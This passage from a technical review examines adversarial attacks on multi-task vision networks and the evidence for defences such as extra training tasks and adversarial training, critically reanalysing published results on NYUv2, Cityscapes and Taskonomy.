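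The attacker raises the targeted loss as far as possible without letting any other loss exceed its clean value. In practice, the attack approximates this with the negative task weights mentioned earlier.

The earlier example shows why an attack can spare depth and lose little of its effect on segmentation. A plain attack on segmentation changes every colour value. A selective attack changes the 40% where the two gradients disagree, so that harming segmentation helps depth, and offsets that help by changing another 40% where they agree. It leaves the remaining 20% unchanged. The depth loss does not rise, and the attack retains 80% of its effect on segmentation. Protecting depth would leave the attack with little effect only if the two gradients agreed almost everywhere.

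On NYUv2, at the same budget as before, the selective attack had these results:

| Task attacked | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth error | Surface normals, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41° |
| Segmentation | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21° |
| Depth | 52.83 | 225.11 | 22.36° |
| Surface normals | 46.93 | 38.03 | 63.29° |

Under this attack, segmentation fell to 12.32, only slightly above the plain attack's 10.11, while depth and normals were slightly better than on clean images. The attack's transferability was about zero, compared with 0.94 for the plain attack on the same network. Transferability therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the network, so a high value for one attack does not mean that a different attack on one output will be visible in the others.

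The selective attack worked even between two very similar tasks. On Cityscapes it reduced segmentation to 10.02 and left part segmentation at 52.07, compared with 51.82 on clean images. It also did more damage to each targeted task than the plain PGD attack, which had reduced segmentation to 11.31. An optimal plain attack would have done at least as much damage, because it could have used the same perturbations. The plain attack must therefore have missed the worst perturbations, so its figures overstate the network's robustness.

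The other tasks in the network gave the targeted task little protection. With half the budget, PGD lowered the mIoU of a segmentation-only network on NYUv2 from 43.26 to 15.81, and the selective attack lowered the multi-task network's from 46.56 to 18.33. On Cityscapes, the multi-task network ended lower, with its mIoU falling from 54.20 to 17.08, while the single-task network's fell from 57.81 to 20.44.

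The results are averages over a dataset, so depth could still have become noticeably worse on some images. The attacker also used the correct answers for every task, including those to be spared, which is why some of those tasks improved. A real attacker would seldom have these answers and might have to use the network's own outputs on the clean images instead, which could preserve the other tasks but probably not improve them.

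An attack on one task does not always harm the others, even when the attacker does not try to spare them. Chen and colleagues, who detect attacks by comparing outputs, report that a PGD attack on one of their two tasks left the other relatively unaffected.

### Tasks the attacker cannot see

The attacks described so far require the gradient of the targeted task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can use the backbone to attack a task without that gradient. One of their examples is a face recognition system, installed at an entrance, that secretly estimates visitors' age and gender. The attacker cannot query the hidden task's head and has no labelled data for that task. But developers often use a publicly available backbone without changing it, so the attacker may have a copy. The attacker may also have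 labelled data for the visible tasks.

The attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose one ability when it is trained further on others. The attacker trains a copy of the backbone on the visible tasks alone, and the copy gradually loses features that the hidden task needs. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the original backbone's features for the altered image match the copy's features for the clean image. A stronger version pushes the features further in the same direction and adds a penalty for errors on the visible tasks.

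Zhe and colleagues tested this on five yes-or-no attributes of faces, with a budget of 8 intensity levels. When smiling was the hidden task, its accuracy fell from 92.11% to 30.59%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Across the five attributes, accuracy on the hidden task was between 81% and 98% before the attack and between 24% and 42% after it. When the attacker could see the visible heads' outputs but not their parameters, the attack was weaker for most attributes but still lowered accuracy to between 23% and 57%.

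Accuracy on the visible tasks rose above 99%, but the attacker made the attacked images from the same tenth of the data used to train the copy, so the copy had already learned the right answers for them. The attack might harm the visible tasks more on new images. Plain attacks on the visible tasks also lowered accuracy on the hidden task, smiling, to 68.34% on average, but they damaged the visible outputs as well. Zhe and colleagues left defences to future work.

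### Selective attacks on adversarially trained networks

A later version of the paper by Guo and colleagues, which cites work from 2026, repeats the selective attack on networks that had undergone adversarial training with PGD. The Cityscapes results below are for an $L_2$ budget of 10. Spread evenly over an image of 256 by 512 pixels, this would change each colour value by about two intensity levels. Each row gives the result for the task under attack:

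| Task attacked | Clean, undefended | Undefended, plain attack | Undefended, selective | Defended, plain attack | Defended, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 54.20 | 10.52 | 14.25 | 21.06 | 28.51 |
| Part segmentation, mIoU | 51.82 | 9.86 | 13.49 | 21.37 | 26.76 |
| Disparity, error | 81.51 | 1,611.60 | 1,026.31 | 229.00 | 165.08 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled mIoU under attack and greatly reduced disparity error. Zhang and colleagues also found that training networks against plain attacks greatly reduced the damage. But the selective attack still harmed mainly its target task. When it lowered the defended network's segmentation score to 28.51, part segmentation was at 52.52 and disparity error at 80.78, both slightly better than the undefended network's clean results. The plain attack had left them at 31.83 and 119.86.

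Sparing the other tasks seems to weaken an attack on segmentation more in a defended network than in an undefended one. The attack that spared them left segmentation 7.5 points higher than the plain attack did in the defended network, and 3.7 points higher in the undefended one. This may only mean that the attack was poorly tuned, because with half the budget it lowered the defended network's segmentation further, to 26.22. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the strongest attack of this kind at a budget of 10 would leave segmentation at 26.22 or lower.

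The loss of clean accuracy from this defence is unknown. Guo and colleagues list identical clean scores for the defended and undefended networks, to the second decimal, which almost certainly means that they reused the undefended scores. Their NYUv2 results suggest that the defended network was in fact worse on clean images. At a budget of 2/255, under a repeated version of FGSM, attacking segmentation left the defended network with a depth error of 58.56, compared with 51.77 for the undefended network. Attacking depth directly left the defended network with a slightly lower depth error, 57.00. Most likely, its depth error was already far above the listed clean score of 40.57 before any attack, so neither attack added much.

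## More training tasks as a defence: the Taskonomy experiments

Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues proposed a defence that needs less computation by training the network on more tasks using only clean images. They supported it with a theorem about attacks on several tasks at once and with experiments on up to 11 tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues then trained 935 multi-task networks and found that the benefit was unreliable.

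### Averaging the gradients

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss of $M$ tasks. Mao and colleagues define a network's adversarial vulnerability as the largest change in this loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. The loss is almost linear for a very small perturbation, so with an $L_2$ budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length. Vulnerability is therefore roughly proportional to the gradient's average length.

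Write $g_c$ for the gradient of task $c$'s loss with respect to the image. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the tasks' gradients, $R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_c g_c$, and its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_c \mathbb{E}\|g_c\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}[g_i \cdot g_j]\Big)$$

Let every gradient have the same mean squared length $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have the same correlation $\rho$. (The theorem also allows correlations that differ between pairs.) The first sum is then $M\sigma^2$, and the second has $M(M-1)/2$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$. This gives a typical length of

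$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

If the tasks are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the length is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. With four uncorrelated gradients of length 1, the sum has length 2 and the average has length 0.5, so the network is half as vulnerable as it would be with one task. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the length is $\sqrt{2.5/4}$, or 0.79. More tasks help much less when the tasks are correlated:

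| Tasks attacked | Length, ρ = 0 | Length, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 |

The derivation assumes small perturbations, equal task weights, and gradients that average zero over the images and have the same typical size. These assumptions are doubtful in practice. The loss is far from linear even within four intensity levels, since 100-step PGD did much more damage than FGSM to Mao and colleagues' segmentation network. They justify the zero average by saying that the network has converged, but convergence concerns the gradient of the joint loss with respect to the parameters. It does not guarantee that each task's gradient with respect to the image averages zero.

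A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only to an attacker who wants to raise the average loss across tasks. In the example with four uncorrelated tasks, the joint attack raises each task's loss half as much as an attack on that task alone would, but an attacker who cares about only one task can still raise its loss by the full amount. The derivation also doesn't use the shared backbone, so it applies equally to four separate networks that receive the same image. If sharing makes the tasks' gradients more alike, as the chain rule suggests, the theorem would imply that the separate networks are more robust.

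Mao and colleagues checked the theorem by measuring gradients. They first treated each pixel of a segmentation as its own task. In a network trained on Cityscapes, the joint gradient became shorter as they included more randomly chosen pixels. It shrank fastest when there were few pixels, probably because those were far apart and only weakly correlated. The joint gradient also shrank as they added tasks on Taskonomy's indoor images. Depth was the exception, which they attribute to its large range of values.

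Correlation between tasks made a large difference in the networks Ghamizi and colleagues tested. Damage here means the relative increase in error, as they measured it. In a network trained on segmentation and depth, attacking depth alone caused depth damage of 5.74, while attacking both tasks caused only 1.99. Another network estimated two versions of depth, one along the line of sight and one straight ahead from the camera. Attacking both caused damage of 5.42 to the straight-ahead version, about the same as attacking that version alone (5.28). Tasks this similar presumably have similar gradients, so little cancels out.

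Cancellation was probably only part of the reason depth was damaged less in the first network. The joint attack damaged segmentation almost as much (0.85) as the attack on segmentation alone (0.86), so the segmentation gradient evidently dominated it.

### The 110 two-task networks

Mao and colleagues' largest experiment used single-task attacks, which the theorem does not cover. They chose 11 Taskonomy tasks, including segmentation, depth, surface normals, edges and reconstruction of the input image. For each main task, they trained one network on that task alone and ten with a second task added, for a total of 110 two-task networks. All the networks had a ResNet-18 backbone, a fairly small standard design. They attacked the main task with 50-step PGD and a budget of four intensity levels.

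The second task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases and on clean images in 70. The average improvement under attack was 10.23%. A few large gains, mostly in depth, raised this average, and the median was about 7.6%. These are some of the individual results, with errors in hundredths:

| Main task | Added task | Clean: alone | Clean: with added task | Attacked: alone | Attacked: with added task |
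|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | Depth | 43.19 | 46.30 | 13.36 | 19.32 |
| Depth, error | Segmentation | 2.85 | 2.73 | 11.49 | 4.71 |
| Depth, error | Surface curvature | 2.85 | 4.69 | 11.49 | 5.04 |
| Surface normals, error | Segmentation | 7.00 | 7.18 | 40.93 | 35.17 |
| Reconstruction, error | Surface normals | 3.47 | 3.59 | 59.30 | 62.30 |

Training on depth and segmentation together improved both tasks on clean and attacked images, but the best segmentation network still lost more than half of its mIoU under attack. Image reconstruction gained nothing on average from a second task, and its error on clean images rose with all ten second tasks.

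Mao and colleagues report an average clean improvement of 4.7%, but the individual scores in their supplement show only 65 improvements and an average change of almost exactly zero. Depth accounts for much of the difference. Five added tasks each reduced depth error under attack by more than a quarter, but four of them raised clean depth error by between 11% and 64%. These four pairs show the same kind of trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as adversarial training.

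Some of the gain under attack probably comes from how Mao and colleagues selected the networks. For each pair of tasks, they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 for the added task and kept the network with the higher robust accuracy. They apparently trained each single-task baseline only once. If the added task had no effect and the networks differed only by chance, the better of two would still beat the baseline two times in three, or in about 73 of the 110 cases. It actually did so in 90, but the comparisons are not independent, because all ten networks with the same main task share a baseline. One unusually weak baseline could therefore produce ten apparent gains.

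The gains under single-task attacks on Cityscapes were also modest, at 1.2 points of mIoU for segmentation and 11% for depth.

### A retest with 935 networks

Ghamizi and colleagues used the same 11 tasks but changed several other parts of the experiment:

| | Mao and colleagues | Ghamizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 110, with two tasks each | 935, with two or more tasks each |
| Weight of an added task | 0.1 or 0.01, whichever was more robust | Same as the main task |
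| Main $L_\infty$ budget | 4 levels | 8 levels |
| PGD steps | 50 | 25 |
| Measure | Score under attack | Increase in error relative to clean error |

They found that extra tasks helped against $L_2$ attacks but not reliably against $L_\infty$ attacks. They tested budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, and the benefit became unreliable above 4/255, the budget that Mao and colleagues used. It was also unreliable with other backbones. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, both larger than ResNet-18, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task equivalents when the attack targeted one task.

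The results under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks may differ because the attacks differed in strength. Ghamizi and colleagues appear to have used a budget of 8/255 for both. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the largest perturbation that the $L_\infty$ budget allows is 443 times as long, in $L_2$ norm, as the largest that the $L_2$ budget allows. The $L_2$ test may therefore have confirmed the theorem only for the tiny perturbations that the theorem assumes.

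Their results for pairs of tasks are also more mixed than their conclusion. The table gives the damage to the main task when the attack targets that task alone, with equal task weights. Lower is better, and the ranges cover four different added tasks:

| Main task | PGD: alone | PGD: with added task | Auto-PGD: alone | Auto-PGD: with added task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
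| Depth, straight ahead | 5.61 | 5.28 to 6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50 to 24.98 |
| Depth, line of sight | 6.40 | 5.93 to 8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08 to 26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 to 9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99 to 17.76 |
| Edges | 22.57 | 12.93 to 19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4 to 171.8 |

Ghamizi and colleagues write that under $L_\infty$ attacks, the single-task network was not more vulnerable than the multi-task ones for any task. Their figures contradict this for normals and edges, where all four added tasks reduced the damage from PGD. The added task reduced the damage in 11 of 20 pairs under PGD and in 9 of 20 under Auto-PGD. The choice of attack matters, since every added task seemed to protect edges from PGD but made them more vulnerable to the stronger Auto-PGD.

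The two groups disagree about segmentation partly because they measure damage differently. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, adding normals as a second task raised segmentation mIoU from 43.19 to 46.35 on clean images and from 13.36 to 16.63 on attacked ones. But if error is one minus the mIoU, the attack increased the error by 52.5% in the single-task network and by 55.4% in the two-task network. The two-task network would therefore be more vulnerable by Ghamizi and colleagues' measure, even though it performed better on both clean and attacked images.

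Both groups tested the same 20 pairs from these five tasks. Once Mao and colleagues' scores are converted to the relative measure, the two sets of PGD results agree for 13 pairs on whether the added task helped, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to choosing a second task, although their different budgets and weights could explain some of the disagreement.

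### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the tasks matters more than their number. They define marginal vulnerability as the change in the network's vulnerability when the attacker adds one more task to the $N$ tasks already under attack. If $V_N$ is the vulnerability over $N$ tasks, the marginal vulnerability is $V_{N+1} - V_N$. For small perturbations and equal weights, they prove that

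$$V_{N+1} - V_N \;\le\; \varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}\|g_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N} \mathbb{E}\|g_i\|\Big)$$

The number of tasks does not appear on the right, and they conclude that the increase does not depend on it. But this is only an upper limit, and a loose one. It can never be negative, even when adding a task makes the network less vulnerable. The triangle inequality gives a tighter limit, where $R_N$ is the average gradient of the first $N$ tasks:

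$$V_{N+1} - V_N \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{N+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\|g_{N+1}\| - \mathbb{E}\|R_N\|\Big)$$

A new task can therefore raise the vulnerability only if its gradient is longer than the current average gradient, and the more tasks there already are, the smaller the possible increase. For example, three uncorrelated gradients of length 1 have an average of length 0.58. Adding a fourth of length 1 reduces this to 0.50, as Mao and colleagues' theorem predicts, but if the fourth has length 10, the average rises to 2.54. The two theorems are compatible because the earlier one assumes that all gradients have the same typical size.

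Ghamizi and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on five tasks and adding those tasks to the attack one at a time. Vulnerability often rose, and segmentation contributed most to the increase. However, they measured vulnerability as the raw increase in the joint loss, which combines cross-entropy for segmentation with average absolute errors for the other tasks. The difference in units could explain some of the effect. Relative to clean error, segmentation was the least vulnerable of the five tasks, although its error has less room to grow.

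This experiment changed the attacker's targets but not the trained network, so it cannot show which tasks a developer should train together. Ghamizi and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding less vulnerable tasks. Their PGD results give this advice little support: segmentation added most to the joint vulnerability, yet it was the best partner for normals, edges and line-of-sight depth.

They also looked for ways to predict, with less computation, which task combinations would be robust. The vulnerability of networks with a small backbone correlated at 0.94 with the vulnerability of networks with a larger one, and clean performance correlated at 0.98 with robustness. Stopping training after 50 of 150 epochs gave a weaker prediction, with a correlation of 0.55. The p-values imply about 25 combinations, so the calculation probably pooled all five main tasks. If so, the high correlations could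 mean only that the edge task is always easier to damage than segmentation, which would not help a developer choose a partner task for either.

### Reweighting the tasks

Ghamizi and colleagues next tested whether different training weights could make the networks more robust. They used weights that Taskonomy's creators had optimised for clean performance, which reduce the influence of tasks with large losses. The change appeared to work very well against PGD, reducing the damage in all 20 pairs. With depth as the main task and segmentation added, damage to depth fell from 5.74 to 1.25.

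The benefit disappeared under stronger attacks. For the same pair, Auto-PGD caused damage of 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with optimised weights. Across the 20 pairs, the optimised weights reduced Auto-PGD's damage in 11, increased it in 8 and made no difference in 1.

Ghamizi and colleagues suspected gradient masking, which would explain this pattern. In a single-task attack, multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change the sign of its gradient, so the weights cannot directly interfere with PGD's steps. They must have changed the trained network in a way that made its gradients less useful to PGD. Auto-PGD still found the harmful perturbations. In a multi-task attack, the weights can also affect the steps directly, because a task with a small weight contributes little to the combined gradient.

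Ghamizi and colleagues' adaptive attack, Weighted Gradient Descent (WGD), addresses this second problem. At every step, it divides each task's current loss by its starting loss, divides the result by the average over all tasks, and uses this ratio to weight that task's gradient. In the same depth example, WGD caused damage of 12.86 with equal weights and 12.66 with the optimised ones.

However, WGD's strength must come partly from something other than its weighting. With one task, the ratio is always 1, so the weighting has no effect. Yet WGD caused damage of 13.57 to the single-task depth network, compared with 5.61 from PGD. More steps or a different step size might explain the gap. Whatever the cause, the original PGD test was too weak to measure robustness.

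The Auto-PGD results also give a rough idea of the noise in these measurements. Ghamizi and colleagues list the single-task networks under both equal and optimised weights, although weights should make no difference with only one task. The two figures for each network differ by up to 17%. Mao and colleagues' average gain of 10% is a different measure, but a gain of that size needs repeated training runs to confirm it.

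### What remains of the claim

The best-supported gain comes from adding segmentation to surface normals. Mao and colleagues found that this reduced the error on normals under attack by 14%, while the clean error rose by 2.6%. In Ghamizi and colleagues' equal-weight networks, it reduced the damage to normals by 31% under PGD, 32% under Auto-PGD and 28% under WGD. The two Auto-PGD figures for the single-task normals network differ by only 3%, so chance is a less likely explanation here than it is for most pairs.

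Even this result may not carry over to other networks. The most direct later test is a study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), published in a journal in December 2025 as *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*. In that study, as described earlier, sharing a backbone on NYUv2 made normals and depth easier to damage with single-task attacks and did not protect segmentation. The shared network also handles depth, so it does not test the normals and segmentation pair on its own.

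Ghamizi and colleagues, who ran the 935-network study, say they reject the generality of the benefit from extra tasks, but not the benefit entirely. Zhang and colleagues overstate this when they write that the study overturned Mao and colleagues' conclusion. Ghamizi and colleagues' reading is fair, because an added task can make a network somewhat more robust to small perturbations, but the gain depends on the tasks, the backbone and the attack, and no one has found a reliable way to predict it.

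Chen and colleagues (2026), who did not repeat either experiment, still describe how to choose the least vulnerable combination of tasks as an open question. They suggest that separate backbones may be more robust than a shared one.

Extra tasks may be more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it. *GAT*, by Ghamizi and colleagues, combines the two for image classifiers, and Mao and colleagues did so for street scenes. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* adds some theoretical support, proving error bounds under which adversarial training of a shared representation on diverse tasks helps protect a new task with little data.

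## Adversarial training on Cityscapes street scenes

Mao and colleagues also tested extra tasks combined with adversarial training in a short experiment on Cityscapes. They trained the same networks with and without the defence, so the results show how much robustness is gained, how much clean accuracy is lost, and whether a second task reduces that loss.

### Sixteen networks

All the networks were DRN-22s, small dilated residual networks in which the tasks share 16 layers and each head has six more. The main task was either segmentation or depth. For each, Mao and colleagues trained one network on the main task alone, one with the other main task as an auxiliary, one with reconstruction of the input image as an auxiliary, and one with both auxiliaries. They trained these eight networks on clean images and another eight adversarially, all for 200 epochs. Every test attack raised only the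 main task's loss, with a budget of four intensity levels.

The single-task networks had standard adversarial training against attacks on their own task. The networks with auxiliary tasks went through two rounds for each batch of 32 images. With segmentation as the main task and depth added, the attacks in the two rounds were

$$\delta_1 = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{seg}(x+\delta), \qquad \delta_2 = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[L_{seg}(x+\delta) + 0.01\, L_{dep}(x+\delta)\big]$$

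After each attack, the developers updated the network only on the attacked images. For the first update, the text of the supplement by Mao and colleagues describes training on all the tasks' losses, but the pseudocode uses only the main task's loss. The supplement also doesn't state the number of steps in the training attacks, explain the auxiliary weight of 0.01, or mention repeated runs. The instructions that Mao and colleagues published with their code cover ordinary multi-task training but not adversarial training.

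### Segmentation and depth under attack

The segmentation results below include two 100-step attacks. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, while Houdini uses a substitute loss designed to lower mIoU itself.

| Training | Tasks | Clean mIoU | PGD | Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Segmentation | 48.58 | 10.15 | 5.04 |
| Ordinary | + depth | 48.61 | 10.51 | 5.14 |
| Ordinary | + reconstruction | 49.61 | 11.22 | 6.24 |
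| Ordinary | + both | 48.19 | 11.52 | 6.21 |
| Adversarial | Segmentation | 41.95 | 19.63 | 17.05 |
| Adversarial | + depth | 43.27 | 21.96 | 19.45 |
| Adversarial | + reconstruction | 43.65 | 20.31 | 17.36 |
| Adversarial | + both | 43.26 | 21.83 | 19.16 |

Adversarial training improved robustness far more than extra tasks did. It more than tripled the single-task network's mIoU under the Houdini attack, while adding a depth task without adversarial training gained only 0.1 points. Even the best adversarially trained network lost more than half of its clean mIoU under attack.

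For depth, the second attack is MIM, a version of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps' direction so that the attack is less likely to get stuck. The table gives average absolute errors:

| Training | Tasks | Clean error | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Depth | 1.799 | 10.80 | 12.04 |
| Ordinary | + segmentation | 1.792 | 9.69 | 10.72 |
| Ordinary | + reconstruction | 1.823 | 9.74 | 10.97 |
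| Ordinary | + both | 1.798 | 10.41 | 11.69 |
| Adversarial | Depth | 2.24 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Adversarial | + segmentation | 2.07 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Adversarial | + reconstruction | 2.15 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Adversarial | + both | 2.15 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Adversarial training protected depth much better than segmentation. MIM raised the depth error to 6.7 times its clean value in the ordinary single-task network, but to only 1.27 times in the defended one. Even under the strongest attack, the defended network had a lower error than the ordinary network had after a single FGSM step (3.16).

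Adversarial training also lost less clean accuracy relative to the robustness it gained for depth than for segmentation. The single-task segmentation network lost 6.63 points on clean images and gained 12.01 on images under the strongest attack in the table, so adversarial training raises its average score only if more than 36% of images are attacked that way. For depth, the threshold is about 5%. Both thresholds assume that a developer cares only about the average score, but real developers may care more about the worst cases.

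### How much of the clean loss did the second task recover?

Adversarial training lowered the single-task network's clean mIoU by 6.63 points, from 48.58 to 41.95. With depth added, the defended network reached 43.27, which recovers 1.32 points, or 20% of the loss. Adding segmentation to depth recovered 39% of the increase in clean depth error:

| Main task | Added task | Clean loss from the defence | Share recovered |
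|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | None | 6.63 points | |
| Segmentation | Depth | 5.31 points | 20% |
| Segmentation | Reconstruction | 4.93 points | 26% |
| Segmentation | Both | 5.32 points | 20% |
| Depth | None | 0.441 | |
| Depth | Segmentation | 0.271 | 39% |
| Depth | Reconstruction | 0.351 | 20% |
| Depth | Both | 0.351 | 20% |

These losses are measured against the ordinary single-task network. The 26% for reconstruction is partly due to this baseline, because the ordinary network with reconstruction was already a point better than the single-task one. Measured against its own ordinary version, the defended network with reconstruction lost 5.96 points, only 10% less than the single-task network's 6.63.

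Adding depth as a second task raised segmentation mIoU by 3% on clean images and by 14% under the Houdini attack. Adding segmentation as a second task reduced depth error by about 8% both on clean images and under attack. The attack still raised depth error by 26%, compared with 27% without the second task, so adding segmentation seems to have made the depth network more accurate in general without making it much less sensitive to attacks.

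### Extra tasks or extra training?

The networks with auxiliary tasks had an advantage unrelated to those tasks, because over the same 200 epochs they received two attacks and two updates per batch, while the single-task networks received one of each. A fairer baseline would have attacked the main task twice per batch.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the joint attacks made the training images more diverse. This is doubtful because the auxiliary depth loss had a weight of only 0.01. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so adding depth changes a step only at colour values where the depth gradient has the opposite sign to the segmentation gradient and is more than 100 times as large. Unless the depth loss is on a much larger scale than the segmentation loss, the second attack mostly repeated the first from a new starting point.

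The networks with reconstruction help separate the two explanations, since they received the same number of extra updates. Under Houdini, the two defended segmentation networks trained without depth scored 17.05 and 17.36, and the two trained with depth scored 19.45 and 19.16. The extra updates that came with reconstruction made almost no difference, while depth added about two points. This is fairly good evidence that depth made segmentation more robust, but it comes from only four networks.

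The evidence for clean accuracy is weaker. Reconstruction raised clean mIoU slightly more than depth did, so extra training could explain the whole gain. Chance could also explain some of it, since the clean scores of the four ordinary segmentation networks varied by 1.4 points even though their auxiliary weights were only 0.001. All three apparent gains are measured against the same single-task baseline, which would come last of four by chance one time in four. The depth baseline also came last, which makes chance less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule out extra training.

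### Were the test attacks strong enough?

Segmentation is harder to attack than classification because the attacker has to change the labels of many pixels at once. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why plain PGD does this badly. If a pixel's correct class has probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. A correctly labelled pixel with $p = 0.9$ therefore contributes 0.1, while an already misclassified pixel with $p = 0.01$ contributes 0.99. As a result, much of the attack goes into increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified, which does not lower the mIoU.

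One remedy is to give correctly classified pixels more weight. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, do this in the early steps of the attack, then gradually move towards equal weights, because misclassified pixels can become correct again if they have too little weight. They found that 100 attack steps reduced the mIoU of an adversarially trained Cityscapes network from earlier work to nearly zero.

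The networks of Mao and colleagues did better than that under 100 steps, and going from 50 to 100 steps lowered the defended single-task network's mIoU by only 0.10 points. But Houdini lowered it by another 2.58 points, so PGD had evidently missed many harmful perturbations. Depth does not have this problem, because the attack raises the same absolute error that the test measures. For the defended depth networks, 50-step PGD, 100-step PGD and MIM gave errors that were identical to two decimals. The attacks had probably converged, although all three follow gradients and could miss the same harmful perturbations.

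Mao and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. The closest equivalent for segmentation is SEA, a set of attacks by Croce and colleagues that appeared three years later. Its results suggest the overestimate may be modest at a budget of four levels. On Croce and colleagues' robust network for Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, SegPGD and SEA gave almost the same mIoU at that budget (64.8 and 64.9). At eight levels, SegPGD gave 41.4 and SEA only 34.6.

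Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most harmful result. These are their Cityscapes figures for one architecture, PSPNet, at a budget of about eight levels:

| Training | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Clean pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.28 | 0.00 | 93.09% |
| Half clean, half PGD images | 61.85 | 0.04 | 92.52% |
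| PGD images only | 32.74 | 16.37 | 83.83% |
| SegPGD images only | 31.19 | 20.29 | 83.32% |

The networks that kept most of their clean accuracy had no robustness, and those with some robustness lost about half of their clean mIoU. Mao and colleagues also trained only on attacked images, but their single-task network lost just 14% of its clean mIoU. Their smaller budget may explain much of the difference, along with their different architecture and training, so their result is a poor guide to how much clean mIoU a network would lose in becoming robust at eight levels.

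Pixel accuracy fell much less than mIoU in these tests. According to *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Cityscapes has 19 classes, and mIoU weights them equally, however few pixels each has. The robust networks probably kept large classes such as road and lost rarer ones. Mao and colleagues report only the average, so the 6.63-point loss could be a small decline in every class or the near-total loss of a few. In driving, failing to recognize pedestrians would matter far more than outlining the road slightly less accurately.

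### One output from each network

Mao and colleagues measured only the main task, and only under attacks on that task. Their results therefore don't show whether an attack on segmentation still damages depth in a defended network.

Mao and colleagues did attack several tasks at once in networks trained without adversarial examples, using larger DRN-105s that weighted every task equally. Under PGD, segmentation mIoU was 15.75 for the segmentation-only network, 16.01 with depth added, and 16.36 with reconstruction as well. Depth error under attack fell from 6.81 with depth alone to 6.08 with two tasks and 5.81 with all three, although clean error was higher with all three (1.96) than with depth alone (1.82). The attacks on the multi-task networks had to divide their budget between several losses, which makes the 0.6-point gain in segmentation look especially small. They did not report the same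 test for adversarially trained networks.

The best scores for the two tasks after adversarial training also come from different networks. The clean mIoU of 43.27 comes from a network trained with a weight of 0.01 on depth, and the clean depth error of 2.07 from one trained with that weight on segmentation. Mao and colleagues do not report how well either network performed its auxiliary task, but performance may have been poor with so little weight on that task. A car that needs both outputs would have to run two networks or one with more balanced task weights, which this experiment did not test with adversarial training.

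## Adversarial training against five attacks on NYUv2 indoor scenes

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of adversarial training on a multi-task network, measuring all three of the network's outputs and varying which tasks the training attacks targeted. Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from all five attacks, even when the training attacks targeted a different task. It also made the network less accurate on clean images, with the largest loss in segmentation.

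### Six networks and five attacks

The network has a fully shared ResNet-34 backbone and three heads, which predict depth, surface normals and a segmentation into 40 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained it once on clean NYUv2 images and five times adversarially. The five adversarial versions all learned all three tasks and differed only in the loss that the training attack raised: segmentation alone, normals alone, depth alone, the plain sum of the three losses, or a balanced combination. Below, each network is named after its training attack, so the depth-trained network was trained against attacks that raised the depth loss.

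The training attacks used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of eight intensity levels. Zhang and colleagues then attacked each of the six networks in all five ways, again using PGD with the same budget. Mao and colleagues had already used adversarial training for multi-task models on street scenes in 2020, although they tested only the main output. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write in one version of their paper that no earlier work had examined adversarial training for such models.

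It is unclear whether the network was trained only on attacked images or on clean ones too. The pseudocode updates the network on attacked images only, while the text describes making attacked images part of the training dataset. The difference could affect the results, because mixing in clean images can raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, as Tsipras and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### The balanced attack

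As mentioned earlier, segmentation dominated attacks on the plain sum of the losses. The balanced attack, which Zhang and colleagues call the Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack, instead tries to maximise the average relative increase in loss over the $N$ tasks:

$$\max_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L_i(x+\eta\beta,\, y_i) - L_i(x,\, y_i)}{L_i(x,\, y_i)}$$

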